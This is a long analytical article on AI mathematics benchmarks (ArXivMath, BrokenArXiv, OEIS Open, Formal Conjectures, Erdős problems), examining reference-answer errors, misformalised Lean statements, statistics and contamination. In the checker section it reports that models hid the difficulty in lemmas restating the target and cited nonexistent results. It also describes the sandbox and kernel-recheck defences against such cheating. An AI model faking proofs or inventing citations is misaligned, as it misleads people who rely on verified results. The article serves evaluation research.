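The most informative error rate comes from Apex, a set of competition problems chosen because leading models failed on them. At a late stage it had 24 problems, but closer checking against the human solutions cut it to 12. Flawed problems are concentrated among those that nobody solves, so any benchmark that selects for difficulty also picks up more errors.

Checking a question against its source paper cannot catch an error in the paper itself, so the reference answer is only as reliable as a preprint that is a few weeks old and usually not yet refereed. The older version of ArXivMath had two partial protections. It used a model to look up whether a paper's authors had published in the area before, and it excluded papers that acknowledged using AI. The prompts for the August version contain neither check. The preference for refuted conjectures may also add some risk, since surprising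 claims are more likely to be wrong than routine ones.

In BrokenArXiv, MathArena's companion test, GPT-6.1 Sol misjudged the truth of one statement in all four of its attempts, twice when asked to prove the false version and twice when asked to prove the true one. Each time it relied on a well-known theorem from 1996, to which the source paper, by Nagy and Zhou, contains a counterexample. The model deserved its bad marks because the preprint was right and the theorem wrong, but it would have received the same marks if the reverse had been true.

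### Current scores

Scores on the new editions are already high. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the August, September and October 2026 editions. Models could run code but had no internet access.

| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96 | 92 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86 | 82 | 80 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82 | 88 | 83 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65 | 64 | 46 |
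| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 44 | 45 | 38 |

Each edition has about 50 questions, enough to separate strong models from weak ones but not to rank models with similar scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scores higher than Gemini 4 Argon in August and lower in the next two months, and their 95% intervals overlap in all three. The August interval for GPT-6.1 Sol runs from 91.7% to an impossible 101.3% because the usual approximation fails for scores near 100%. Dekoninck and colleagues also treat repeated attempts at the same question as independent, which makes some of the intervals too narrow.

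High scores provide a check on the reference answers. A model will seldom match a wrong reference answer by accident, so if GPT-6.1 Sol agrees with 90% of the reference answers, probably no more than about 10% of them are wrong. For August, the limit is nearer 4%. This reasoning fails if the model and the paper make the same mistake, or if the wrong answer is an obvious guess. Such agreement is still better evidence than ten minutes of review, and it was not available when the best models answered half the questions correctly.

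Scores are much lower on MathArena's ArXivLean, which requires Lean proofs of statements from new papers. On its September edition, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 36% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47%. These scores are lower partly because Lean's library is missing some results, and the questions are also different, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

### What a correlation of 0.95 means

The main evidence for ArXivMath's validity is that its scores agree with those on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of Epoch AI's expert-written benchmark, which had errors of its own. Dekoninck and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 across 28 models, which could not happen if most of ArXivMath's questions were broken. A test produced by software and a day of review therefore ranks models much as a test written by mathematicians does.

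However, the 28 models differ greatly in strength, which alone raises the correlation. Stronger models do better on both tests, as they probably would on a chemistry exam, so much of the 0.95 may reflect general ability rather than anything specific to research. Both tests also score final answers, so a model that guesses well without proving anything gains on both.

The two tests would agree much less closely among models of similar strength. If the models' ArXivMath scores were only a fifth as spread out, with the same line relating the two tests and the same scatter around it, the correlation would fall from 0.95 to about 0.52. The lower figure is the relevant one for people who consult a leaderboard to compare the top few models, as they usually do.

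A correlation also cannot reveal errors that lower every model's score alike. In another experiment, Dekoninck and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each write 65 questions from September's papers, and nobody reviewed the questions. All three sets put four test models in the same order, though the four were far apart. But the scores themselves depended heavily on which model had written the questions. Gemini 4 Argon scored 76% on the questions by GPT-6.1 Sol and only 52% on its own, while GPT-6.1 Sol stayed between 89% and 93%.

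### BrokenArXiv

BrokenArXiv tests whether a model will claim to prove something false. Dekoninck and colleagues take a conjecture that a new paper disproves and ask the model to prove it. An LLM judge gives three points if the model calls the statement false, two if it admits that it has no proof, and none if it presents one. The judge does not have to decide whether a long argument is valid. When three stronger models re-marked the responses to the September edition, each agreed with the original marks at least 96.9% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 83% on that edition. It claimed a full proof for 2% of the false statements but for 66% of their true counterparts, so it was not simply declining to give proofs. A model that always replied "I cannot prove this" would get 67%, more than nine of the eleven models tested, so the score measures honesty about proofs more than the ability to find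 them. BrokenArXiv also depends on the preprint being correct as much as ArXivMath does, because if the refutation is wrong, a model loses points for proving a true theorem.

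## OEIS Open and conjectures chosen by a language model

OEIS Open, which Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI released in August 2026, is a benchmark of 492 conjectures written in Lean. Unlike ArXivMath, it has no reference answers. A model solves an item by submitting a formal proof of the conjecture or of its negation. Google's Gemini models chose the conjectures and wrote the formal statements, and Adamczewski did not recheck the statements before testing other models on them.

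### The encyclopedia and one of its conjectures

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is a public database of number sequences, such as the primes and the Fibonacci numbers. It has more than 385,000 sequences, according to *Sequencelib* (2026), which describes a project to rewrite the encyclopedia in Lean. An entry gives a definition and the first terms, often followed by formulas, references and remarks. Some remarks are conjectures, which contributors typically post after noticing a pattern in the terms they have computed.

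Amiram Eldar and Thomas Ordowski proposed one such conjecture in 2019. It concerns the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(n − 2), written as a fraction in lowest terms. They conjectured that, for n above 2, the numerator minus the denominator is a multiple of n exactly when n is prime. For n = 7, the sum is 137/60 and the difference is 77, a multiple of 7. For n = 6, the sum is 25/12 and the difference is 13, which is not a multiple of 6.

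The conjecture is false, and a language model proved this in Lean for $19. The counterexample is n = 283,686,649, the square of the prime p = 16,843. This p is a Wolstenholme prime, which means that p³ divides the numerator of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(p − 1). For most primes, the highest power of p that divides it is p². In the longer sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(p² − 1), the terms whose denominators are multiples of p add up to the shorter sum divided by p, so p² still divides their numerator. The other terms pair off, since 1/k + 1/(p² − k) = p²/(k(p² − k)), and p² divides the numerator of each pair. The numerator of the whole sum is therefore divisible by p². Subtracting the last term, 1/(p² − 1), leaves a fraction whose numerator and denominator have the same remainder when divided by p², so their difference is a multiple of p².

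A search through small values of n would not find this counterexample, but a number theorist who thought of Wolstenholme primes could have written the proof in an afternoon.

### How Gemini chose and formalised the conjectures

The formal statements come from *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind tested an automated prover on open problems. The team started with 2,649 open conjectures from the encyclopedia and asked Gemini to select 500 that were non-trivial, mathematically interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automated theorem proving. A Gemini-based agent then wrote them in Lean. Eight stopped working after a Lean upgrade, which left 492.

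Those criteria make sense for trying out a prover, but they limit what a benchmark score can measure. Leaving out famous problems removes the ones that mathematicians are known to have attempted, and asking for good candidates favours problems that a machine can solve. The score is a success rate on conjectures that a language model chose as likely to be solvable, so it gives little evidence about the other 2,149, let alone about open problems in general.

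To guard against formalisation errors, Tsoukalas and colleagues required their prover to start with "test lemmas", short proofs that the formal definition produces the first few terms of the sequence. This catches many wrong definitions, but not one that gives a different sequence with the same first terms, or a mistake in the conjecture itself, such as a missing condition on n.

The prover, AlphaProof Nexus, is a specialised system in which copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write partial proofs and revise them in response to Lean's error messages. A cheaper model ranks the attempts, and an olympiad-level prover called AlphaProof tries to fill the gaps. Of the 492 conjectures, the system proved 44 that a manual review judged to be correctly formalised and previously unproven. The statements it failed to prove did not need this review, so most of the 492 had passed only the automatic tests when they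 reached Adamczewski.

### What the checker can establish

Adamczewski's code is meant to withstand attempts to cheat. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the safeguards in detail for FrontierMath Erdős, a later benchmark with a similar method. The model can run programs in a container that has no network access. Only the text of its proof leaves the container, so tampering with its copy of Lean would not help.

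In a second container, a program called Comparator compiles the trusted statement and the submission separately. The submission must prove the identical statement, including every definition the statement depends on, and may use no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. Comparator then runs the whole proof through the kernel from scratch, because a Lean file can contain instructions that switch off kernel checking while it compiles.

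Models do produce the kind of proof that such a checker is meant to reject. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined their system's best failed attempts on Erdős problems and found that it often moved the whole difficulty into a helper lemma that restated the target. Other attempts relied on "established results" that did not exist. Lean treats an unproved lemma as a gap, even if it comes with a confident citation that a human referee might accept.

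Even a counterexample found by computer needs a formal proof. Felix Fröhlich conjectured in 2022 that 201,886 × 3^m − 1 is not prime for any positive m. A model disproved this with m = 39,101, which required proving in Lean that the resulting 18,662-digit number is prime.

These checks remove nearly every doubt about the grading, but they don't test whether the formal statement matches the original conjecture. Adamczewski announced the results of *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026) on a mailing list for people interested in the encyclopedia, and within hours its members had found two bad disproofs. Antti Karttunen pointed out that the AI had confused two sequences in one of them. D. S. McNeil found the other, in which the conjecture was about every positive n and the counterexample was n = 0. A separate language model, which had the encyclopedia entry and was restating the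 proof in ordinary English, had added a warning that 0 is not positive, but the warning had no effect on the verdict.

Another member, M. F. Hasler, asked how a wrong disproof could pass automated verification, and observed that even "positive" is ambiguous, since the French word includes zero. Adamczewski replied that the problems were misformalised, so the disproofs were correct proofs about the wrong statements.

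### Why disproofs count

Conjectures based on a few hundred computed terms are often false, and the false ones are usable only because a model can prove the negation. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together settled 153 of the conjectures, and about a third of the fifty most expensive solutions are disproofs.

Accepting disproofs also means that a defective statement can raise scores instead of lowering them. If a formalisation omits the condition that n is positive, and the claim fails at n = 0, any model that tries n = 0 gets a point. Under a proofs-only rule, nobody could solve the item, and the defect would lower every model's score. Conditions are easy to omit when formalising a remark from the encyclopedia, so the errors in OEIS Open probably push scores up more than down.

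### Results and the recheck

Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492 conjectures (30%) with a budget of $50 per conjecture. A recheck removed three solutions because of defective formalisations, leaving 144 (29%). On OEIS Open Lite, a random subset of 100 conjectures, the best score with a budget of $200 per conjecture was 44%, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one percentage point of each other.

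The rise from 30% to 44% exaggerates the benefit of newer models and more money. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 settled the same 35 conjectures, which must all be in the 100-item subset because Fable 5 attempted only those items. Opus 4.8 had therefore solved at least 35% of the subset on a quarter of the budget, so the gain on the same items is at most nine percentage points. The subset also seems to be slightly easier than the full set.

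AlphaProof Nexus had solved 9%, with 44 proofs. That comparison is also uneven, because all 44 had passed a manual review for correct statements and novelty, while the 147 had not. Still, 144 is more than three times as many. The better underlying model probably explains most of the improvement, since giving the models more elaborate agent loops did not raise their scores on the subset. Tsoukalas and colleagues had found something similar on nine Erdős problems. A basic version of their system could also solve all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. With smaller models, it solved none.

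Three defective statements among 147 solutions is a low rate for statements that an AI wrote and nobody reviewed as a set. Adamczewski thinks the rate is low because conjectures about integer sequences mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, so their formal versions don't depend on long chains of definitions. He still recommends scepticism about any conjecture settled for less than $5. Of the two bad disproofs from the mailing list, one cost about a dollar and the other cost less.

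A low cost is a useful warning sign that a conjecture may be defective, but a sound conjecture can also be cheap to settle if it is easy. About two-thirds of the 153 solutions cost $11 or less. If the recheck caught most of the defects, the typical cheap solution correctly answers an easy question.

### What "research-level" means here

A problem can stay open because capable people tried it and failed, or because hardly anyone tried. Partial results and failed approaches in the literature show which is true of a well-known problem, but most of the conjectures in OEIS Open have no such record. One person proposed 37% of the conjectures, and 47% have an encyclopedia entry that lists no links or references. The 47% figure is only a rough measure of neglect, since the links in an entry may concern the sequence and not the conjecture. Many of the conjectures are also recent. About 20 of the 50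 most expensive solutions concern conjectures dated 2022 or later.

Some of the solutions suggest that people had put little effort into the question before. In 2015 Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured that, for any fixed positive integers k and s, the sums of 1/(d + k)^s over all the divisors d of n have different fractional parts for different n. The disproof uses k = 31 and s = 1. The divisors of 5 give 1/32 + 1/36, and the divisors of 1,829 give 1/32 + 1/62 + 1/90 + 1/1860. Both sums equal 17/288, which can be checked by hand. The model's run cost $25, but a short program could have searched for such a pair at any time since 2015.

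Other conjectures were much harder to prove. In 2025 Aspen Meissner conjectured an upper bound on the sum of the remainders when 1², 2², …, n² are divided by n. The accepted proof cost $86 and uses Gauss sums and Dirichlet L-series, standard tools of analytic number theory. In a percentage score, that proof counts the same as the divisor example.

Some of the 492 items also overlap. The conjecture about harmonic sums appears twice, under two sequences, and the square of 16,843 disproves both versions. Ten of the fifty most expensive solutions concern congruences of one type, all proposed by Peter Bala, in which the difference between two terms is divisible by a high power of a prime. A model that has learned to prove one of these is more likely to prove the others. The score therefore reflects fewer than 492 independent tests, so its margin of error is wider than the usual formula gives.

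A more telling comparison is with problems that a mathematician chose for their interest and difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of that benchmark's 68 problems, with a budget of $300 for each. Bad luck is very unlikely to explain the gap, because a model able to solve even 10% of such problems would have less than one chance in a thousand of failing on all 68.

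Results missing from Lean's library account for part of the gap. Epoch AI cites the unit distance problem, where an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean. But models settle over 40% of one set of open problems and none of the other, so the two sets clearly pose different kinds of difficulty. Both sets contain open problems and use formal verification, so these features aren't enough to make a score a measure of research ability.

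### Testing Adamczewski's defence

Adamczewski accepts that the significance of the conjectures is uncertain and that most have probably received little attention. He still maintains that the results show that language models can prove open conjectures on their own at modest cost, and that the benchmark compares models fairly.

The first claim is well supported. Even if the recheck missed ten defective statements for every one it found, more than a hundred solutions would remain. The models worked without human help, and the kernel checked every step. It is less certain that the conjectures were open, since the status of most of them rests on a remark in the encyclopedia. Access to 476,000 arXiv papers did not improve the models' scores on the subset. This is some evidence that the conjectures were open, because access might have helped if many of the answers had already been published. However,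 the collection stops in 2022, and a model may also reproduce a published argument from its training data without looking it up.

Adamczewski's argument that defects favour no model strongly is sound for models released at about the same time. The three known defects amount to 0.6 percentage points on the full set, too little to change the order of two models whose scores clearly differ. However, because the budget is fixed in dollars, scores also depend on prices, and a price cut could raise a model's score without any change to the model.

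Comparisons over time are harder to defend. Across all of Adamczewski's experiments, models settled 160 of the 492 conjectures, and the accepted proofs are public. Tsoukalas and colleagues had already published their own proofs in May. A model trained on this material can reproduce the solutions, which would raise its score by up to 33 points. Testers could use only the 332 unsolved conjectures, but every model in the original experiments scores zero on those by definition. A new model that solved a few of them would look better than its predecessors even if it were no stronger, because the test would exclude conjectures the older models had solved by luck but still count the new model's lucky solutions.

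## Formal Conjectures and the errors found in publicly reviewed statements

Most of the conjectures in OEIS Open had passed only automatic tests when Adamczewski used them. Formal Conjectures, a public repository that Google DeepMind released in May 2025, is stricter. People who know both Lean and the subject must review every statement before it is added. In *Formal Conjectures*, Moritz Firsching, Paul Lezeau and colleagues describe the repository and report the number and types of mistakes that contributors have had to fix. Their figures are some of the best evidence on how many errors human review misses.

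### What the repository contains

The repository has 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. Another 2,923 are solved research problems, which have a proof in ordinary mathematical writing but often not in Lean. The remaining 2,994 are textbook facts, general lemmas and tests of definitions. Almost half of the statements (3,424) come from the Erdős problems, and 1,800 come from the encyclopedia of integer sequences that OEIS Open also draws on. Most of the rest come from Wikipedia, research papers and Ben Green's list of open problems.

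One problem can produce several statements. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, and mathematicians conjecture that one exists with 4k rows for every positive k. A contributor can enter the general conjecture, the known cases up to k = 166, and the first unknown case, k = 167, as separate statements. The general conjecture and the k = 167 case are both open, and a proof of the general conjecture would settle both. The repository therefore has fewer than 1,642 separate open problems.

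Formal Conjectures includes easy statements to help check that the hard ones are formalized correctly. For example, if a contributor defines Hadamard matrices incorrectly, a known case may turn out to be false in Lean, which reveals the mistake long before anyone works on the conjecture.

Many problems ask for a value, so a contributor has to turn them into theorems. For "What is the smallest n with property P?", the Lean version has two gaps, one for the value and one for a proof that the value is right. Lean can check the proof but not whether the value is informative. As long as some n has the property, a model could give "the smallest n with property P" as the value and prove it correct without finding the number. Firsching and colleagues leave it to mathematicians, or to AI systems with enough mathematical sense, to judge whether the value is informative. For yes-or-no questions, a model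 may prove either the statement or its negation.

According to Google DeepMind's *Ways to contribute*, anyone can propose a statement by announcing their plans and submitting the Lean file for review, and corrections to faulty statements are especially welcome. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, but most recent submissions involve AI tools. Reviewers also use language models to compare a statement with its source, and they run the prover AlphaProof on submissions before accepting them.

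### Three levels of misformalisation

Firsching and colleagues classify misformalisations into three levels by where the mistake began. At the translation level, the source is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version does not match it. At the underspecified level, the source is accurate but leaves out a detail that experts would supply. At the source level, the written problem is not what its author intended.

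Many translation errors come from Lean's conventions. For example, one contributor defined a class of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial fitted the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials was automatically true. The corrected definition requires only the coefficients up to the degree to be odd.

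Another definition was meant to describe groups with polynomial growth. It required constants C and d such that, for every n, at most C·n^d elements lie within n steps of the identity. At n = 0 the count is 1, but C·0^d is 0 unless d = 0. If d = 0, the bound is the constant C, so only finite groups qualify. The definition therefore wrongly excluded the integers, where 2n + 1 numbers lie within n steps of 0. Requiring the bound only for n ≥ 1 fixes this.

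The question in Erdős Problem 1054 is whether f(n)/n becomes arbitrarily large for a certain function f. A misplaced bracket in the Lean version changed the question to whether f(n)/n is itself infinite for infinitely many n, which is impossible for a ratio of two whole numbers.

Green's Problem 58 is an example of an underspecified source. Green asks whether, for any two sets A and B of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members, some member of A plus some member of B must be composite. Green means this for large N, as a number theorist would assume, but the Lean version covered every N. For N = 1, both sets can only be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the statement is false.

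The most instructive error in a source statement is in Erdős Problem 728. The problem is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, with a and b both larger than εn and a + b larger than n + C log n. As written, this is trivial when ε is below 1. If a and b both equal n, the two products are equal, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n once n is large. The intended problem also requires a + b to exceed n by no more than a constant multiple of log n. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, the repository's page for the problem, gives the corrected version and notes that the Erdős problems website still displayed the trivial one.

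This vagueness affected one of the best-known AI results. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) recounts that Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied the argument, and Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, had formalised it. But the proof settled only one reading of the question. Participants in the site's forum worked out which version Erdős must have meant and judged the result partial. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to that version, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January. Lean had accepted both proofs, so people who knew the subject had to recognise that the first did not fully answer the intended question.

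Problems also change as people copy them. Erdős Problem 918 concerns how many colours an infinite graph needs so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. In a 1968 paper, Erdős and András Hajnal required certain subgraphs to need at most countably many colours. A 1969 paper by Erdős omits "at most", so the subgraphs must need exactly a countably infinite number. This version has a trivial answer, because a subgraph with no edges needs only one colour. AlphaProof found a trivial answer even when the subgraphs have to keep all the original graph's edges between their vertices.

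### How formalisation changed Erdős Problem 978

Trying to write a question in Lean sometimes shows that the question is incomplete. Erdős Problem 978 is about a polynomial f of degree k that has integer coefficients and cannot be factored. The original question was whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides f(n). After several attempts at a Lean version, two conditions were added to the question on the website.

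One condition is that the degree k must be greater than 3. If k is 3, then k − 2 is 1, and f(n) could have no prime factors, so it would have to equal 1 or −1. A cubic polynomial can do that only a few times. An earlier Lean version on Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* page allowed every degree above 2, so the cubic case alone made it false.

The other condition is that no prime power p^(k−2) may divide every value of f. This is needed because f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 4 has degree 4 and cannot be factored, yet none of its values is squarefree. The product of four consecutive numbers is always a multiple of 24, so every value of f is a multiple of 4.

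The Lean statement seems to have remained faulty even after revision. A later version of the page requires k to be above 3, excludes degrees that are powers of two, and records the answer as "true". But its condition on prime powers uses the exponent k − 1 instead of k − 2. This allows a counterexample, n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8, which has degree 5 and cannot be factored. All its values are multiples of 8, so none is free of cubes. Yet its value at n = 0 is 8, which is not divisible by the fourth power of any prime, so the polynomial meets every condition in the Lean statement. The error is easy to miss because the same condition is correct for another theorem on the page.

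### What the 291 fixes show

Firsching and colleagues classify 291 misformalisations that contributors have fixed.

| Level | Type | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresenting the source, such as omitting a hypothesis | 140 | 48% |
| Translation | Overlooking how Lean represents numbers and other objects | 103 | 35% |
| Translation | Syntax, such as a misplaced bracket | 9 | 3% |
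| Underspecified | Conventions the source leaves unstated | 23 | 8% |
| Source | Errors introduced when people repeat a problem | 15 | 5% |
| Source | Mathematical errors in the original | 1 | 0.3% |

Almost half of the fixes thus correct plain misrepresentations of a clear source. Erdős Problem 944 concerns whether a suitable graph exists for every k from 4 upwards, but the Lean version fixed the set of vertices before choosing k. Each of these graphs needs at least k vertices, so no single finite set works for every k. A reviewer can find this error by patiently checking the order of the quantifiers, which takes no rare expertise.

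Some errors could fit more than one type. The website's text of Erdős Problem 128 said "subgraph" where the problem needs "induced subgraph", which keeps every edge the original graph has between the chosen vertices. Firsching and colleagues count this as an unstated convention, because the problem is trivial otherwise. They acknowledge it could also be a copying error, since Erdős wrote "induced" in his 1993 paper.

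The table includes only errors that people found, so it probably underrepresents source errors. A Lean expert can fix a bracket without knowing the subject, but noticing that Erdős meant something else requires knowing the literature. The total of 291 also cannot be turned into an error rate for the present repository, because it already appeared in the paper's first version, when the repository had only 2,615 statements. According to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), the number of fixes had reached 511 by 2 October 2026. A high number of fixes may mean that contributors make many mistakes or that they look hard for them.

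### Proof attempts as an audit

An open problem that a prover settles with little effort is either easier than people thought or incorrectly stated. Firsching and colleagues therefore regularly run AlphaProof and other provers on the whole repository, trying to both prove and disprove each statement, and read the proofs that result. Most of these proofs reveal misformalisations. People outside DeepMind who try their own provers on the statements find more of these errors, and the maintainers pass corrections on to the original sources.

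Tsoukalas and colleagues used the same method when they ran AlphaProof Nexus on 353 Erdős statements from the repository. Experts compared each solved statement with the original problem and accepted nine solutions. When real successes are this rare, a few defective statements can account for a large share of the apparent ones. If 2.5% of the 353 statements, or about nine, had been easy to settle because of a defect, about half of the solutions counted without the experts' check would have been false.

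Two of the nine problems the system solved, Erdős Problems 125 and 741(i), were ambiguously worded. They ask about the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. The share among the first N numbers may not approach a limit as N grows, so mathematicians distinguish a lower density from an upper one. The Lean statements used natural density, which exists only if there is a limit, and the system found proofs for that version. The maintainers then changed the questions to lower density for Problem 125 and upper density for Problem 741(i), and the system solved both again.

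For Green's Problem 57, the correction made the question harder. The system first solved it for real-valued functions, but Green explained that the challenge was the complex-valued case, which the system could not solve immediately. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample. The researchers formalised it, and the system proved that it works.

A defect in a formal statement doesn't always invalidate the result. The Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 had an unintended extra hypothesis that could have made the problem easier. Aristotle's proof never used this hypothesis, so it also settles the problem without it.

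This kind of audit requires provers to attempt disproofs as well as proofs. Otherwise a false statement looks the same as a very hard one and can stay in the set for years. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) lists 16 unprovable statements in a 2021 set of competition problems that is among the most widely used in the field. *Ax-Prover* (2025), by contrast, describes a prover that detected a fault in a machine-written statement about prime numbers and proved its negation.

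The method also misses statements that are wrong but still hard. If a missing condition turns one difficult conjecture into another, no prover will settle it quickly, and the mistake will remain. A successful proof may not reveal an error either. For example, a continuous function f on a closed interval has a maximum, meaning that there is an x such that f(x) ≥ f(y) for every y. With the quantifiers reversed, the statement says that for every y there is an x such that f(x) ≥ f(y), which is trivial because x can equal y. A reader would notice this error in a famous theorem, but *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) warns that a weakened statement is especially likely to go undetected because it can still be proved.

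The maintainers publish numbered snapshots that never change and put corrections into the next one, so that models tested in different months can be compared on the same statements. As a result, scores on an old snapshot are based on a test that contains errors the maintainers already know about.

### Fourteen unfaithful statements in a hundred

Reviewed statements still contain a fair number of errors. Firsching and colleagues report an audit of 100 statements not labelled open, in which 14 were unfaithful to their source. Seven of these had harmless changes in meaning, four could not be proved as written, and three were too weak, so proving them would establish less than the original theorem.

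The seven harmful statements affect the score most. The four unprovable ones limit a perfect prover to 96%, and the three weak ones may give it credit for theorems it has not proved. With a sample of only 100, the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 22% for all unfaithful statements and from about 3% to 14% for harmful ones.

The error rate for research-level statements may be higher. The repository's first frozen set of 100 non-open statements, a random sample, contains only 50 research results, along with 34 tests, nine general lemmas and seven textbook facts. Tests and lemmas are short, and most already have a Lean proof in the repository, so few can be unprovable. If the audited statements had the same mix and all 14 errors were in research results, the error rate for research results would be 28%.

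Open conjectures may differ again. Errors in them are harder to notice because there is no known proof to compare with the Lean version, but the conjectures also get more attention from provers and outside contributors.

### Seventeen status changes in a hundred

The repository also has a frozen set of 100 open statements, which Firsching and colleagues drew at random from the 1,029 in the first snapshot. They have since reclassified 17 of the 100 as solved. Three of these had already been solved in the literature before they were added to the set, and most of the other 14 were presumably solved afterwards.

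These two numbers affect a score differently. A later solution makes the set less useful for testing newer models, which may have read the proof, but results from before the solution still stand. An earlier solution means that the problem was already solved when models were tested on it. Solutions to at least three of the 100 open statements could have been in a model's training data, although Firsching and colleagues called the statements a "zero-contamination" test in the first version of their paper because they held that no solution could be. There may be more than three, since only the earlier solutions that somebody has noticed are counted. Firsching and colleagues also set the starting score at 0% on the ground that no formal proof of an open statement exists. But a model that has read an ordinary proof only has to translate it into Lean, which is hard but doesn't require discovering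 a proof.

Firsching and colleagues have since released a second pair of frozen sets. They chose the new open statements for their mathematical importance and for high confidence that the Lean version is correct. This should reduce defects, but because these statements were not sampled at random, a score on them no longer estimates performance on the whole repository.

### What this implies for sets with less review

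If a reviewed collection has 14% unfaithful statements, an unreviewed collection of the same problems, written by the same method, very likely has more. The evidence is less clear when comparing different sets of problems.

The *Annals* dataset has 50 theorems from one of the leading mathematics journals. People wrote the Lean versions and reviewed them by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search for mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* reports errors in 11 of the 50 formalisations (22%), all corrected before release. In another seven cases, the published paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false. By comparison, a pilot study in *The Faithfulness Gap* found that software had changed the meaning of 19% of the statements it formalised from graduate-level analysis. The recheck of OEIS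 Open, whose statements had received the least human review, removed only three of 147 solutions.

People who worked carefully on difficult theorems made mistakes about as often as software did on easier ones. Conjectures about whole numbers appear to have the fewest mistakes, which fits Adamczewski's explanation that they avoid long chains of definitions. But the figures measure different things. Half of the 14 unfaithful statements in Formal Conjectures were harmless, while the OEIS Open figure covers only defects that produced a wrong solution and that somebody then caught. A strong model that searches every statement for errors, as in the *Annals* project, will also find more than a reader who checks only the solved ones.

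Collections in ordinary language, such as ResearchMath-14K, have no Lean statements, so the translation errors that make up 87% of the fixes in Formal Conjectures cannot occur in the same form. But software that extracts and rewrites a problem can also drop a hypothesis, and it carries over every unstated convention and error in the source. A prover cannot test the result because there is no formal statement to prove or disprove.

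The status figures are also hard to apply to other collections. If 3% of the 8,313 problems that ResearchMath-14K labels open were already solved, that would be about 250 problems. The true number could well be higher, because volunteers search the literature for solutions to Erdős problems, and few people do this for a question from a workshop handout. But Erdős problems also attract an unusual number of AI attempts, so an obscure collection would probably have fewer than 14 new solutions per hundred problems over the same period, and its maintainers would be less likely to hear of them.

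## The Erdős problems and what open means on a curated list

Almost half of the statements in Formal Conjectures come from Erdős Problems, a website that the mathematician Thomas Bloom started in 2023. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) wrote more than 1,500 papers and, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), posed thousands of questions. Bloom wants to catalogue all of them. According to *Erdős problems in the AI era*, the site's database had 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026, 576 resolved and 645 unresolved.

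Anyone who builds a benchmark from this list copies its status labels too, so a score on "open Erdős problems" depends on how Bloom decides what is open.

### How a problem gets its label

Each problem has a page with a statement, references, a status and a discussion thread. Readers send in corrections and newer references, and Bloom credits them on the page. A problem stays open until somebody points him to a solution, so the label means only "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", as Bloom put it (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*, 2025).

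The label "open" is stronger evidence that a problem is unsolved when the problem is well known. If dozens of specialists work on a conjecture, one of them would almost certainly hear of a proof and tell Bloom. But if Erdős asked a question once, in a survey that few people read, a solution could sit in a journal for forty years without anyone connecting it to his question.

The site has little information about difficulty either. Bloom lets readers record whether a problem looks difficult or tractable, but by December 2025 nobody had done so for Problem 486, for example.

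### October 2025: ten problems that GPT-5 did not solve

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted about ten Erdős problems that GPT-5 had identified, all marked open on Bloom's site. He also reported substantial partial results for another eleven. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes these events, and The Decoder adds that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

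GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. Bloom, who had not known of those papers, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). Weil deleted the post. A month later, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney accurately reported that GPT-5 had located published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial progress on ten more.

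The ten corrections are useful because, as Sawhney and Sellke note, mathematicians have wasted a good deal of effort on Erdős problems that somebody had already solved. The relevant paper may never mention Erdős, so finding it requires recognising the same question in different notation. The corrections amount to about 1.5% of the 685 problems that the site still listed as open at the end of that month.

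But finding a proof in the literature and inventing one are different abilities, and most grading methods cannot distinguish them. A referee or a proof checker would accept a correct argument copied from a 1970s journal as readily as a new one.

### Seven hundred problems marked open

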